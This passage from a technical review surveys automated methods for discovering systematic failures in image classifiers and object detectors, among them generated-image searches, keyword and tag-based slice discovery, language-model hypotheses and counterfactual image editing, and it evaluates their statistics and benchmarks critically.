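The ratio also depends on how often Imagen puts the fly on a flower when the prompt mentions no flower. If the classifier labels flies on flowers as bees 0.72% of the time and flies in general only 0.0014% of the time, then at most one in 497 of the ordinary fly pictures can show a similar fly on a flower. If another generator put one fly in ten on a flower, the baseline rate would rise to about 0.072% and the ratio would fall to about 10, even with the same classifier. The 0.72% is therefore a better guide to how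 serious the failure is on these pictures.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The team ran the fly comparison ten more times, stopping each run at 10 bee errors or at 20,000 pictures without one. The runs without a flower produced no bee errors, while those with a flower had an average bee error rate of 0.58% (p = 0.00015). Two vision transformers, classifiers that process an image as a set of patches, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Their bee error rates rose 114-fold and 13.5-fold but stayed below 0.03%.

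The appendix lists 36 more pairs, under a looser rule based only on the classifier's top prediction. ResNet-50 labelled 7.35% of flying robins as hummingbirds, compared with 0.0032% of robins in general, and 17.86% of jeeps parked in snow as snowplows, compared with 0.30% of jeeps in general. It labelled 75% of white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls.

### Whether the failures carry over to other pictures

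Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish comparisons with 30 pictures per prompt from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. The p-values in this table were calculated for this report from the published counts. They use a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the added detail made no difference.

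| Source of pictures | Mistake | Errors without the detail | Errors with the detail | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | fly as bee | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.002 |
| DALL-E 2 | crayfish as chainlink fence | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Google Image Search | fly as bee | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.49 |
| Google Image Search | crayfish as chainlink fence | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |

Neither photograph result is significant on its own. If flowers had no effect and two of the 60 fly photographs happened to be misclassified, both would be in the same group about half the time. All four comparisons point the same way, which gives the claim some support, but the photographs alone are too few to establish it.

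The results from Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, are mixed. Failures on crayfish rose from 4 to 16 when the prompt included a net. Failures on flies rose only from 1 to 2 when it included the flower, so the strongest DALL-E 2 result did not replicate.

A larger test ran five separately trained ResNet-50s on the first 100 photographs that Google returned for each of the 36 extra pairs. In six pairs, the mistake was more common with the added detail. The share of robins labelled as hummingbirds rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the robin was flying, and the share of lighthouses labelled as submarines rose from 0.4% to 2.7% when the lighthouse stood on a small island. In the other 30 pairs, none of the classifiers made the mistake on any photograph, with or without the detail.

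The team suggests that 100 photographs were too few to show these errors. That is a good explanation for a mistake that occurs once in a thousand pictures, but not for the envelopes. If the classifiers had mislabelled photographs of white envelopes with a red dot as often as ResNet-50 mislabelled the generated ones, they would have labelled about 75 in every 100 as ping-pong balls. Similarly, 42% of the generated pictures of white, fluffy feather boas were labelled as Maltese dogs, but none of the photographs were. Either the search engine returned photographs that did not fit the description, or Imagen's pictures were unusual in some way that the caption does not mention.

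### Large sets of failures and how they transfer

The pipeline can also produce failures in bulk. Flamingo captioned the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that are hard for classifiers. Imagen generated up to 1,000 pictures from each caption, and the team kept pictures that the classifier got wrong. This gave 12,332 failures for a ResNet-50 and 9,536 for a vision transformer.

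To see whether the failures were specific to one training run, the team retrained each classifier from a different random start. The new ResNet-50 failed on 78% of the pictures the original ResNet-50 had failed on, and the new vision transformer failed on 77% of the original transformer's failures. Larger models first trained on a bigger dataset did better but still failed on 39% to 53% of the ResNet set and 50% to 61% of the transformer set. These rates are high, given that the original ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong even when only its first answer counts.

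When several models misclassify the same generated picture, they may share a weakness, or the picture may not show the requested class, in which case every good classifier "fails" on it. In a check of 2,000 Imagen pictures, 3.95% did not show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from a different WordNet family. These shares grow when only the misclassified pictures are kept. If 1.45% of pictures showed the wrong kind of object and the classifier failed on 5% of the rest, nearly a quarter of the pictures kept would be the generator's mistakes.

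The training photographs offer some evidence about the causes. The transformer labelled one generated image of a mushroom, with a human hand and grass in the background, as a snail. Its ten closest training images, judged by the features of a vision transformer, were all snails with similar backgrounds, while the closest mushroom images had no hands.

When 5% of each training batch came from the generated failures, the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures of the same type rose from about 6% to 88%, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only half a percentage point. The held-out pictures came from the same generator, so this does not show that the classifier improved on real photographs of mushrooms in people's hands.

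Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) later built a benchmark, *ImageNet-D*, by using diffusion models (the type of generator that includes Imagen and Stable Diffusion) to place objects in varied backgrounds, textures and materials. These pictures reduced the accuracy of vision models, including CLIP and a chat model that accepts images, by up to 60%.

### Failures the search can miss

Wiles and colleagues stress that their method can show that failures exist but "cannot prove their absence". A search that finds no failures would give a meaningful guarantee only if the generator produced pictures in the same proportions as the real world, and the many blue crayfish showed that it does not. Imagen might almost never draw a lawnmower falling from the sky, for example, though ImageNet contains such a photograph. A caption can also leave out the detail that caused the error, as happened with one crayfish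 that the classifier labelled a fence.

The search can miss large failures even in a class it has examined. For Persian cats, the pipeline found that green backgrounds raised the overall failure rate to 0.64%. The prompt "it is walking in the snow" raised it to 8.15%, and led the classifier to mistake the cats for snow leopards five times as often as green backgrounds did. Imagen rarely puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt mentions snow, so the search had little chance of finding this failure.

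Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues at Bosch measured this gap in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023). They listed 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car, and generated 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car." When CLIP sorted the pictures by combination, some combinations made up less than one picture in 10,000. When the prompts named each combination, each made up at least one picture in 200.

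Their own method, PromptAttack, therefore starts from a list of conditions and needs no captioner. It tests a selection of combinations that covers every possible set of three values at least once. For minivans, this cut 18,720 combinations to 1,230, with 16 pictures each. The method ranks the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in a label, so that a few badly drawn pictures have little influence.

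One of the worst prompts described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows. Changing only one condition, such as the colour or the weather, did not cause this error, so a search that varies one detail at a time would probably have missed it. PromptAttack also found a harmful error with pictures of people. For some descriptions, including old African men with long hair, a classifier labelled up to 25% of the pictures as apes.

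The team checked in two ways that the minivan failure was real. First, ConvNeXt-B, a stronger classifier, labelled only 1% of the generated pictures as snowplows, so most of them must have shown recognisable minivans. Second, the team found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. The classifiers labelled between six and eight of these as snowplows, and even ConvNeXt-B got six (38%) wrong. The generated pictures had therefore made ConvNeXt-B look much more reliable than it was. Sixteen photographs is a small sample, but the difference between 1% and 38% is too large to be chance.

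PromptAttack can only find failures among the conditions on its list. Metzen and colleagues describe it as complementary to the DeepMind pipeline, which can find conditions that nobody had thought of. PromptAttack can then test those conditions in combination with others.

### What better generators changed

This kind of search depends more on how closely the generator follows the prompt than on how good its pictures look. Metzen and colleagues planted 20 errors in a classifier and tested how well different versions of Stable Diffusion helped find them. Version 1.5 did far better than the newer 2.0 and 2.1. The team attributes this to its pictures matching the prompts more closely. Cutting generation to five steps made the pictures visibly worse but hardly affected the search.

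More recent generators follow prompts well enough for specialised subjects. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, compared six generators on pictures of vehicles seen from directly above. Three versions of Stable Diffusion often got the viewpoint or the size of objects wrong, or ignored parts of the prompt, so the team used Google's Imagen 3. They generated 5,453 pictures across nine kinds of scene and tested three detectors, each trained separately on three collections of aerial photographs. Urban scenes were a weak spot for all nine trained models and industrial scenes for seven.

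Panev and colleagues then retrained the detectors with a few thousand real photographs of the weak scenes. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose in eight of the nine cases, by up to 13 points. However, those gains were measured on the generated pictures, so they are weaker evidence about real aerial photographs than their size suggests. The generated pictures also came without labels for where the vehicles are, so two vision-language models proposed boxes around the vehicles, and a person rejected more than 40% of them.

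Newer generators follow prompts more closely but produce less variety. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on pictures from 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025. Classifiers trained on newer generators' pictures tended to do worse on real photographs, because those pictures clustered around a narrow, attractive style. The study is about training, but the narrowing should also matter for testing. If a generator draws most flies in the same way, a search that starts from "a photograph of a fly" will cover fewer of the situations in which a classifier might fail.

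A neural network, at least, can also still tell better generated pictures from photographs. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to tell which of four leading open generators had made a picture. It was right every time on new prompts, while people choosing between two generators were right 63% of the time. Fine texture alone identified the source almost perfectly. An ordinary classifier may or may not react to these traces. If it does, the caption would wrongly attribute the error to the flower instead of the texture. Testing a caption on several generators and on photographs reduces this risk.

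*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) covers four modern generators. In its experiments with models trained only on generated pictures, the error on such pictures still gave at least a rough idea of the error on real ones. Generated pictures are therefore more useful for ranking possible failures than for estimating how often they will happen.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes a search that avoids generating millions of random pictures. It borrows a method from the statistics of experiments, varying several conditions at once according to a plan and then estimating the effect of each. With five conditions that each take two values, a plan can use eight pictures instead of all 32 combinations. Such small plans have trouble separating the effect of one condition from the joint effect of two others, and the orange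 minivan shows that joint effects matter. Sarkar tested the analysis only on simple computer-drawn scenes, using 400 pictures or more, and left pictures from diffusion models to future work.

The captioners used in some of these searches make errors of their own. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), a study of vehicle detectors, used an image-to-text model to describe why a detector failed on generated pictures of cars and trucks. The study reports that the model also tended to describe failures in ordinary photographs where the detector had none. The DeepMind pipeline is less exposed to this problem because it treats a caption only as a hypothesis and measures the failure rate on new pictures.

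A caption sometimes omits the cause of a failure. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used a generator to paint unusual objects into street photographs, removed the failed attempts by hand, and tested detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. An object's position in the scene affected the results more than what the object was, and the same few scenes produced most of the misses. A caption such as "a toaster on the road" would have suggested that the toaster was the cause.

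## Bias-to-Text, PRIME and LADDER: keywords, tags and hypotheses about errors

The DeepMind pipeline captions generated images. A captioner can also caption the photographs a model gets wrong in an ordinary test set, which removes the risk that a generator drew the wrong object. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, built Bias-to-Text, which does this and reduces the captions to a few keywords.

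### Bias-to-Text and its CLIP score

Bias-to-Text works on one class at a time. A captioner, ClipCap, describes each misclassified photograph of that class. A keyword extractor then picks up to 20 words or short phrases from the captions. Unlike Domino's phrases, these keywords can be anything the captioner writes.

A frequent word may mean nothing, because captions of misclassified waterbirds will mention birds whatever the cause of the error. Kim and colleagues therefore score each keyword by how much closer CLIP places it to the wrong images than to the right ones:

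s(a) = (1/|W|) Σ cos(a, x) over x in W − (1/|R|) Σ cos(a, x) over x in R

Here W is the set of images of the class that the classifier got wrong, R is the set it got right, and cos(a, x) is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of keyword a and image x. Suppose "bamboo" has an average similarity of 0.2200 to the misclassified waterbirds and 0.1915 to the correctly classified ones, a difference of 0.0285. Kim and colleagues give "bamboo" a score of 2.85, so their published scores appear to be 100 times the difference. "Bird" scores −0.09 because it fits both sets about equally well.

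The keyword describes the misclassified images, so it is the opposite of the shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the keyword for misclassified blond people is "man", because the classifier associates blond hair with women. In Waterbirds, the keywords for waterbirds describe land backgrounds, and those for landbirds describe water. Kim and colleagues also scored the keywords for a second classifier, trained with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest error. They used the true group labels for this training.

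| Class | Keyword | Score, ordinary training | Score, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond (CelebA) | man | 1.06 | not found |
| Waterbird | bamboo forest | 3.61 | not found |
| Waterbird | forest | 2.27 | 1.97 |
| Landbird | seagull | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Landbird | beach | 2.45 | 1.15 |

"Seagull" is an odd keyword for a landbird. The captioner probably identified the bird from the beach behind it, which is the same mistake the classifier makes.

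The score for "forest" hardly falls after DRO, although DRO makes the classifier much better on waterbirds over land. This can happen because the score depends on what the errors have in common, not on how many there are. If a classifier made only three mistakes on waterbirds, all in forests, "forest" would still get a high score, so the score cannot replace a measured error rate.

As a check, Kim and colleagues ranked the waterbird photographs by similarity to each keyword and measured how well the ranking separates right from wrong predictions, where 0.5 means no separation. For "bamboo" the value was 0.29, meaning that a correctly classified photograph matched the word better than a misclassified one only 29% of the time. Across keywords, this measure had a −0.95 correlation with the CLIP score. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures use the same CLIP similarities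 and the same split into right and wrong predictions, and differ only in whether they compare averages or ranks. Having people label which photographs contain bamboo would have been an independent test.

The team audited CLIP as a classifier on ImageNet's training photographs. It often labelled ants as bees when the keyword was "flower", and horizontal bars as swings when it was "playground". The flower result resembles the one Wiles and colleagues found for flies. It comes from real photographs and a different classifier, which makes the shortcut more credible. However, CLIP also scored the keywords, so the auditing model and the audited model were the same.

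Some keywords exposed mistakes in the dataset instead. For the class "fly", the keyword "bee" led to photographs of bees that annotators had labelled as flies but the classifier had identified correctly. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes, the keywords were "cave" for wardrobes, "fire" for stoves and "hole" for toilet seats. An ImageNet classifier did well on the same kinds of objects from high-income countries.

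Kim and colleagues then used the keywords to repair the classifiers. They used CLIP to sort the training photographs into groups, such as men and non-men, and trained a new classifier on those groups with DRO. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.4% on CelebA and from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds. DRO with the true group labels reached 90.0% and 89.9%, so the inferred labels worked about as well. But the team already knew that gender and background were the shortcuts, so they wrote the group prompts to match. On an unfamiliar dataset, someone would first have to decide which of the 20 keywords matter.

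Changing the captioner mostly affects the more specific keywords. All five captioners that Kim and colleagues tried produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake". The team expects worse captions for medical and satellite images, which are rare in the web data used to train captioners.

### PRIME and combinations of tags

A single keyword cannot describe a failure that needs several conditions at once, such as the orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2024) searches for combinations of words. Before examining any errors, it tags every photograph with the Recognize Anything Model, which lists the things, colours and actions it recognises, such as "orange", "grass" and "walking" for a fox. PRIME discards tags that are rare within a class, then examines the classifier's accuracy on the images that match each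 combination of up to four remaining tags.

Let A(S) be the accuracy on images of the class that carry all the tags in a set S. PRIME reports S as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

- At least s images carry all the tags.
- A(S) ≤ A(class) − a, so the accuracy is well below that of the whole class.
- A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + bₙ for every tag t in S, where n is the number of tags, so that dropping any tag gives an easier group.

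In one search, Rezaei and colleagues set s to 30 images and a to 30 percentage points. They generally set b to 10 points for pairs of tags, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four. The condition on b keeps descriptions short. If "black, branch, zoo" were no harder than "black, branch", PRIME would not report the longer set.

The clearest example comes from Living17, a collection of animal photographs in 17 classes. The classifier got 86.2% of apes right. The accuracies below are for new photographs that were not used in the search.

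| Tags on the photograph | Accuracy on apes |
|---|---|
| hang | 70.1% |
| branch | 69.2% |
| black | 73.2% |
| hang, branch | 56.3% |
| hang, black | 56.3% |
| branch, black | 54.7% |
| hang, branch, black | 41.2% |

Dropping any one tag from the triple raises accuracy by at least 13 points, well over the 5 points required. Accuracy on the triple was 41.9% on the photographs used for the search and almost the same on new ones. Across all the three-tag failure modes in Living17, accuracy on new photographs fell by an average of 26.8 points when all three tags were present, 17.1 points with two of them and 8.2 points with one.

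PRIME's groups are easy to interpret because the tags that describe a group also determine which images belong to it. The description therefore matches the images unless the tagger makes a mistake. The same tags can be used to select new photographs for testing. Domino clusters the images first and then chooses a phrase to describe each cluster, so the phrase doesn't determine which images belong and can't be tested as directly.

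Rezaei and colleagues also measured how well CLIP's embedding space reflects what people would call similar. They took pairs of CelebA photographs that share at least five of the 40 recorded attributes, such as hair colour or glasses. In 34% of cases, such a pair lay further apart than two photographs chosen at random. Clusters in that space can therefore miss some images that have the relevant attributes and include others that don't. The test used only one CLIP model and counted all attributes equally, though two faces that share five minor attributes may not look much alike.

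The number of possible tag combinations grows quickly with the number of tags. With 100 tags there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. With 200 tags the total is 16 times as large. Rezaei and colleagues used around 100 tags or fewer per class, and their search of Living17's 88,400 images took under five minutes and found 132 failure modes. Checking every combination becomes impractical with larger sets of attributes, so Chen and colleagues designed a faster search for HiBug2.

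Besides taking computing time, a large search can find low-accuracy groups by chance. A group of 30 apes drawn at random from a class with 86% accuracy would fall 30 points below it about once in 70,000 draws, but a search over millions of combinations has many opportunities to find such a group, even though most combinations have too few images to count. PRIME makes no statistical correction for this. Its main safeguard is the test on new photographs, which the ape example passes easily.

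Tags can also be ambiguous. The classifier got 82% of foxes right, but 35% of those in zoo photographs tagged "white", a tag that could describe the fox or another object. In their main comparison, Rezaei and colleagues avoided turning tags into sentences because a language model might write "a white fox". The tagger must also suit the type of image, so PRIME would need a specialised tagger for X-rays.

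### LADDER and hypotheses from a language model

In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue that clusters are incoherent and tags are incomplete. Their system searches with whole sentences and uses a language model to find what the sentences have in common.

LADDER starts from a collection of sentences, such as photograph captions or radiologists' reports. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones and retrieves the sentences closest to the difference. These describe things that tend to appear in the correctly classified images but not in the misclassified ones. For a classifier that detects a collapsed lung, for example, many of the sentences might mention chest tubes.

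The language model reads these sentences and writes hypotheses, such as that the classifier relies on chest tubes, along with sentences for testing each one. LADDER then scores every image by its similarity to the test sentences and compares the classifier's accuracy on images with and without the attribute. It keeps a hypothesis if the classifier does much worse on images without the attribute. This comparison relies on a vision-language model to identify which images have the attribute.

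To repair the model, LADDER uses each hypothesis to give every image a rough label, then fine-tunes a separate last layer for each hypothesis using the images that fit it best and worst. It then combines the predictions of these classifiers. Many repair methods focus on the single worst group, which Ghosh and colleagues argue can increase errors on other groups.

LADDER was tested on six datasets. Three, including Waterbirds and CelebA, contain ordinary photographs, and the other three contain chest X-rays or mammograms. On chest X-rays it recovered the chest-tube shortcut that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found by hand.

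The main baseline for repair was deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of a classifier on data with equal numbers from each group. In the three comparisons that the paper highlights, LADDER's accuracy on the worst group was 3.2, 5.2 and 14.4 percentage points higher than DFR's (relative increases of 3.6%, 7.3% and 21.1%). In the last of these, worst-group accuracy was about 68% with DFR and about 83% with LADDER.

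Zhang and colleagues repeated the repair step ten times on two of the datasets, using the slices and trained networks that the LADDER team released. They also used slices from Domino and from FACTS, which exaggerates a classifier's shortcuts before clustering its errors. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its variation between runs.

| Source of the slices | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
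| LADDER | 89.6% ± 1.4 | 87.8% ± 1.5 |
| Domino | 89.8% ± 2.2 | 82.7% ± 0.2 |
| FACTS | 88.9% ± 2.8 | 60.0% ± 1.1 |

On Waterbirds, the three methods' results differ by less than repeated runs of a single method do. LADDER does better on CelebA, but it trains one classifier per slice, while the other two used a single repaired classifier, so its advantage could come from better slices, the repair method, or both.

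### What counts as a hit

Evaluations of these systems define success differently. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a hit means recovering a shortcut that researchers already knew about. Zhang and colleagues, who built GH-ESD, collected precision-at-10 scores for several systems, mostly from the original papers. NICO++ contains photographs in contexts such as grass, rock and water, and its column gives scores for the hardest setting, where 95% of each class's training images share one context.

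| System | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Bias-to-Text | 0.92 | 0.64 | not reported |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Domino, the oldest of the four, has a perfect score on Waterbirds, so the dataset can no longer be used to compare strong methods. But Domino scored only 0.62 there when Konforti and colleagues ran it on their concept bottleneck models. Such a large gap suggests that the audited model and the settings can matter more than the search method, and that scores from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking methods.

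PRIME has no list of known failures to check its results against. It reports combinations of tags that pass its thresholds, and Rezaei and colleagues confirm these failures by showing that accuracy is also low on new photographs. This is good evidence that a failure is real, even if nobody planted it, but it doesn't show how many failures the search missed. To compare PRIME with Domino, the team measured how well each description matched its own images and how poorly it matched other images of the same class. PRIME did better, but CLIP scored the matches, and a group selected by its tags is easier to describe with those tags.

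Bias-to-Text found failures on ImageNet and Dollar Street that nobody had planted, but the evidence for each is mostly a keyword, a score and some example photographs. A keyword such as "cave" for wardrobes is believable because people can see why it would confuse a classifier. Judging keywords this way is a weaker test than measuring a drop in accuracy, and it favours explanations that already sound plausible.

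### Finding failures on single objects

A classifier gives one answer per picture, but an object detector can find nine cars in a street scene and miss the tenth. If a search counts the whole picture as an error, it will describe the street, when the detector may have missed the car because a tree was in front of it. Zhang and colleagues designed GH-ESD for this case and first presented it in December 2025 as SliceLens. It examines individual objects that the detector found or missed, false detections, and regions where the detector outlined an object wrongly.

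They criticize both the embeddings and the tags used in earlier methods. An embedding of the whole picture blends everything in it, so a small missed object may hardly affect the embedding. Tags can't easily express resemblance, as in "a dumpster that looks like a truck", or one object hiding another.

GH-ESD gets its hypotheses from two places. A language model lists likely difficulties from a short description of the task, without looking at any pictures. A vision-language model also captions regions in a sample of the images, and a language model turns recurring details in those captions into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then receives the position of each object and a hypothesis, and has to answer yes or no. GH-ESD uses the model's raw scores for the two answers, z(yes) and z(no), to calculate how well object u fits hypothesis h:

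c(h, u) = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

If the score is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match is 0.88. If the two are equal, it is 0.5.

To test a hypothesis, GH-ESD keeps the objects whose match score with the hypothesis is above 0.5, sorts them, and slides a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line relating match score to error rate. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. At a slope of 0.2, the error rate rises by 6 percentage points as the match score goes from 0.6 to 0.9. "Suitcases that will not close" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because its error rate rose and fell without a clear trend.

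Because the rule takes the steepest of many windows, it is more likely to give a positive result by chance, especially when windows can hold as few as five objects. It would also miss a failure mode whose errors are equally common at every match level above 0.5, however high the error rate, because there would be no slope. The team also tried a rank correlation test, which stayed stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses. It did about as well as the rule, with a combined score for precision and recall of 0.78 compared with 0.77.

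The team built a benchmark called GESD to evaluate the method, using about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, and pooled the errors. Three computer vision researchers studied them and defined 21 error slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to these slices.

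Finally, the team replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, so a method cannot lose credit for finding a real failure outside the reference list, as it could in Domino's benchmark. This also makes the task easier than auditing a real detector, which would also make many unrelated errors.

| Method | Precision-at-5 | Precision-at-10 | Precision-at-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
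| FACTS, adapted to detection | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug2, with a GPT model | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2, with Gemini | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

HiBug2 is close to GH-ESD on the five best matches but does worse on lower-ranked ones. FACTS does badly partly because the team had to mark a whole image as an error whenever any box in it was wrong.

Tags also produced many more candidates. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, and 36% of them matched one of the researchers' slices in meaning. GH-ESD returned 102, of which 74% matched. GH-ESD's slices covered 90% of the researchers' list, and HiBug2's covered 71%. The shorter list matters in practice as much as the precision does, because an engineer could read 102 sentences in an afternoon. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches and also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured their wording.

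Two smaller experiments are relevant to the criticism of whole-image methods. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", precision-at-10 was 0.80 when the model processed each face and 0.60 when it processed whole images. In a test on NICO++, an embedding model similar to CLIP scored 0.51 as the matcher, compared with 0.69 for the vision-language model that GH-ESD uses. Once the embeddings exist, the embedding model takes 0.1 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 10 seconds for the vision-language model, so it could still be useful for a first pass over a very large collection.

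The language model's list of likely difficulties reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62 on its own, nearly the same as HiBug2. The hypotheses from captions of the data reached 0.21 alone, and combining the two gave 0.73. Most of the successes were therefore failures that a language model could anticipate from a description of the task. This may partly reflect the benchmark, since its reference slices are ones that three experts recognised and described.

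GH-ESD reached an average precision-at-10 of 0.81 on the 21 segmentation slices, with no baseline for comparison. It scored zero on one slice, of surfboards that the model missed because they were lying on land.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair a detector that missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. They grouped photographs of bicycles partly by whether each image fitted the hypothesis, then fine-tuned the detector on them, giving extra weight to the groups with the highest losses. Average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 for fine-tuning without the weighting. But the weighted version used a learning rate five times as high, so the higher rate may explain some of the gain. A fair test would use the same learning rate for both versions or tune it separately for each.

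## LANCE: rewriting a caption and editing the photograph to match

Comparing different photographs makes it hard to tell why a vision model fails. A detector may miss more bicycles when a person partly hides them, but those photographs also differ from other bicycle photographs in distance, lighting and background, any of which could explain the misses. Editing a single photograph avoids this problem. If a classifier recognises a dog sled until an editor turns the huskies into schnauzers and changes nothing else, the change of breed caused the failure.

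In *LANCE* (language-guided counterfactual images, 2023), Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology automated this test. Bias-to-Text and the DeepMind pipeline caption only the images that the audited model got wrong, but a model can also label an image correctly for a poor reason, for example by recognising the huskies and not the sled. LANCE edits photographs whether or not the model labels them correctly, so it can expose these cases too.

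### Rewriting the caption

LANCE first captions the photograph with the captioning model BLIP-2, which is set to write at least 20 words. For a photograph from the ImageNet class "dog sled", the caption might be "a group of husky dogs wearing red harnesses pulling a wooden sled along a snowy trail with pine trees behind them". This caption is invented, but one of the paper's examples is changing huskies to schnauzers.

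A language model then rewrites the caption, changing one thing at a time. The team chose five kinds of change:

- The subject, such as schnauzers in place of husky dogs.
- The object, meaning the thing that the subject acts on. In this caption that is the sled.
- The background or the weather, such as a misty trail.
- An adjective, such as blue harnesses in place of red ones.
- The style of the image, such as a painting in place of a photograph.

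The rewriter is LLaMA-7B, an openly available language model from Meta. Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 600 example edits written by GPT-3.5 turbo, 200 for backgrounds and 100 for each other kind. The fine-tuned model then wrote about 35,000 edits of ImageNet captions.

Some edits would change the correct answer. If the sled became a wagon, "dog sled" would be the wrong label, and a classifier that answered "wagon" would be counted as wrong. LANCE therefore uses a sentence-embedding model to measure how close each edit is in meaning to the class name, and discards the edit if the similarity reaches 0.5. It also discards edits that mean nearly the same as the words they replace.

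The team checked 500 rewritten captions by hand and found that the model had made the requested kind of change in 89% of them. Most of the other cases came from confusion over which word was the object or the adjective. The label filter had a false negative rate of 1.6%, where a false negative is an edit that changed the label but passed the filter. In one such edit, for the class "space bar", the rewriter replaced a typewriter with a painting. The filter passed it because "painting" is not close in meaning to "space bar", although removing the typewriter also removed the space bar.

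### Editing the photograph

LANCE renders the new caption with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, guided by the text. Changing one word in the text usually changes the whole picture, so LANCE uses two techniques from earlier research to preserve the rest of the picture.

The first, prompt-to-prompt editing, uses attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the caption influences each part of the picture at each step. The editor saves the maps for the original caption and reuses them while generating the image from the new one. The area that "husky" controlled takes its content from "schnauzer", and the trees stay where they were.

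Another set of maps records how the parts of the picture relate to each other. Reusing these maps for most of the steps preserves the shapes and layout, which suits a change of colour but prevents a change of scene. No single setting works for every edit, so LANCE tries six, reusing the maps for 40% to 90% of the steps.

Prompt-to-prompt editing needs a record of how the generator drew the original picture, which doesn't exist for a photograph. The second technique, null-text inversion, reconstructs one. It runs the generator backwards from the photograph to noise and saves every intermediate state. Running the generator forwards again should reproduce the photograph, but the result drifts away from it because the generator exaggerates the caption's influence. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with an empty prompt and one with the caption, then moves from the empty-prompt prediction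 towards the caption prediction and well past it.

Null-text inversion cancels the drift by adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt at every step k. It looks for the embedding ∅ₖ that minimises

‖zₖ₋₁ − Sₖ₋₁(ẑₖ, ∅ₖ, c)‖²

where zₖ₋₁ is the saved state, ẑₖ is the current state, c is the caption and S is one denoising step. After this, the process reproduces the photograph closely, and the caption is still free to change.

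### The filter on edited pictures

Some edits fail, either by ignoring the new word or by altering too much. LANCE checks each picture with CLIP directional similarity. Let x and c be the original photograph and caption, and x′ and c′ the edited ones. CLIP embeds the pictures with E_I and the captions with E_T. The measure is the cosine similarity between the change in the captions and the change in the pictures:

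cos = (E_I(x) − E_I(x′)) · (E_T(c) − E_T(c′)) / ( |E_I(x) − E_I(x′)| · |E_T(c) − E_T(c′)| )

If the picture changed as the captions describe, from husky towards schnauzer, the cosine is high. If the editor changed the trees instead, the two differences point in unrelated directions and the cosine is near 0.

The paper is inconsistent here. The printed formula is one minus this cosine, and the algorithm keeps a picture when the result is above 0.2. Under a literal reading, LANCE would discard a faithful edit with a cosine of 0.9, which scores 0.1, and keep an edit that went the wrong way, with a cosine of −0.5, which scores 1.5.

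The filter almost certainly uses the cosine itself. One minus the cosine makes sense as a quantity to minimise, and the earlier work that Prabhu and colleagues cite for the measure uses it that way. The threshold of 0.2, however, comes from the editor InstructPix2Pix, which requires a cosine of at least 0.2. The documentation of Georgia Tech's *LANCE* code also credits InstructPix2Pix for some techniques. This reading is based on the thresholds and citations, not on the code that ran the experiments.

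Directional similarity has weaknesses even with the right sign. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Preserve or Modify?*, found that it favours edits that change a lot and is affected by parts of the picture unrelated to the edit. *EditCLIP Representation Learning for Image Editing* (2025) proposes a replacement that embeds the original and edited pictures together, and reports closer agreement with human judgements than existing CLIP-based measures. LANCE also uses CLIP to check that the edited picture matches the new caption better than the old one.

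### What the edits did to four classifiers

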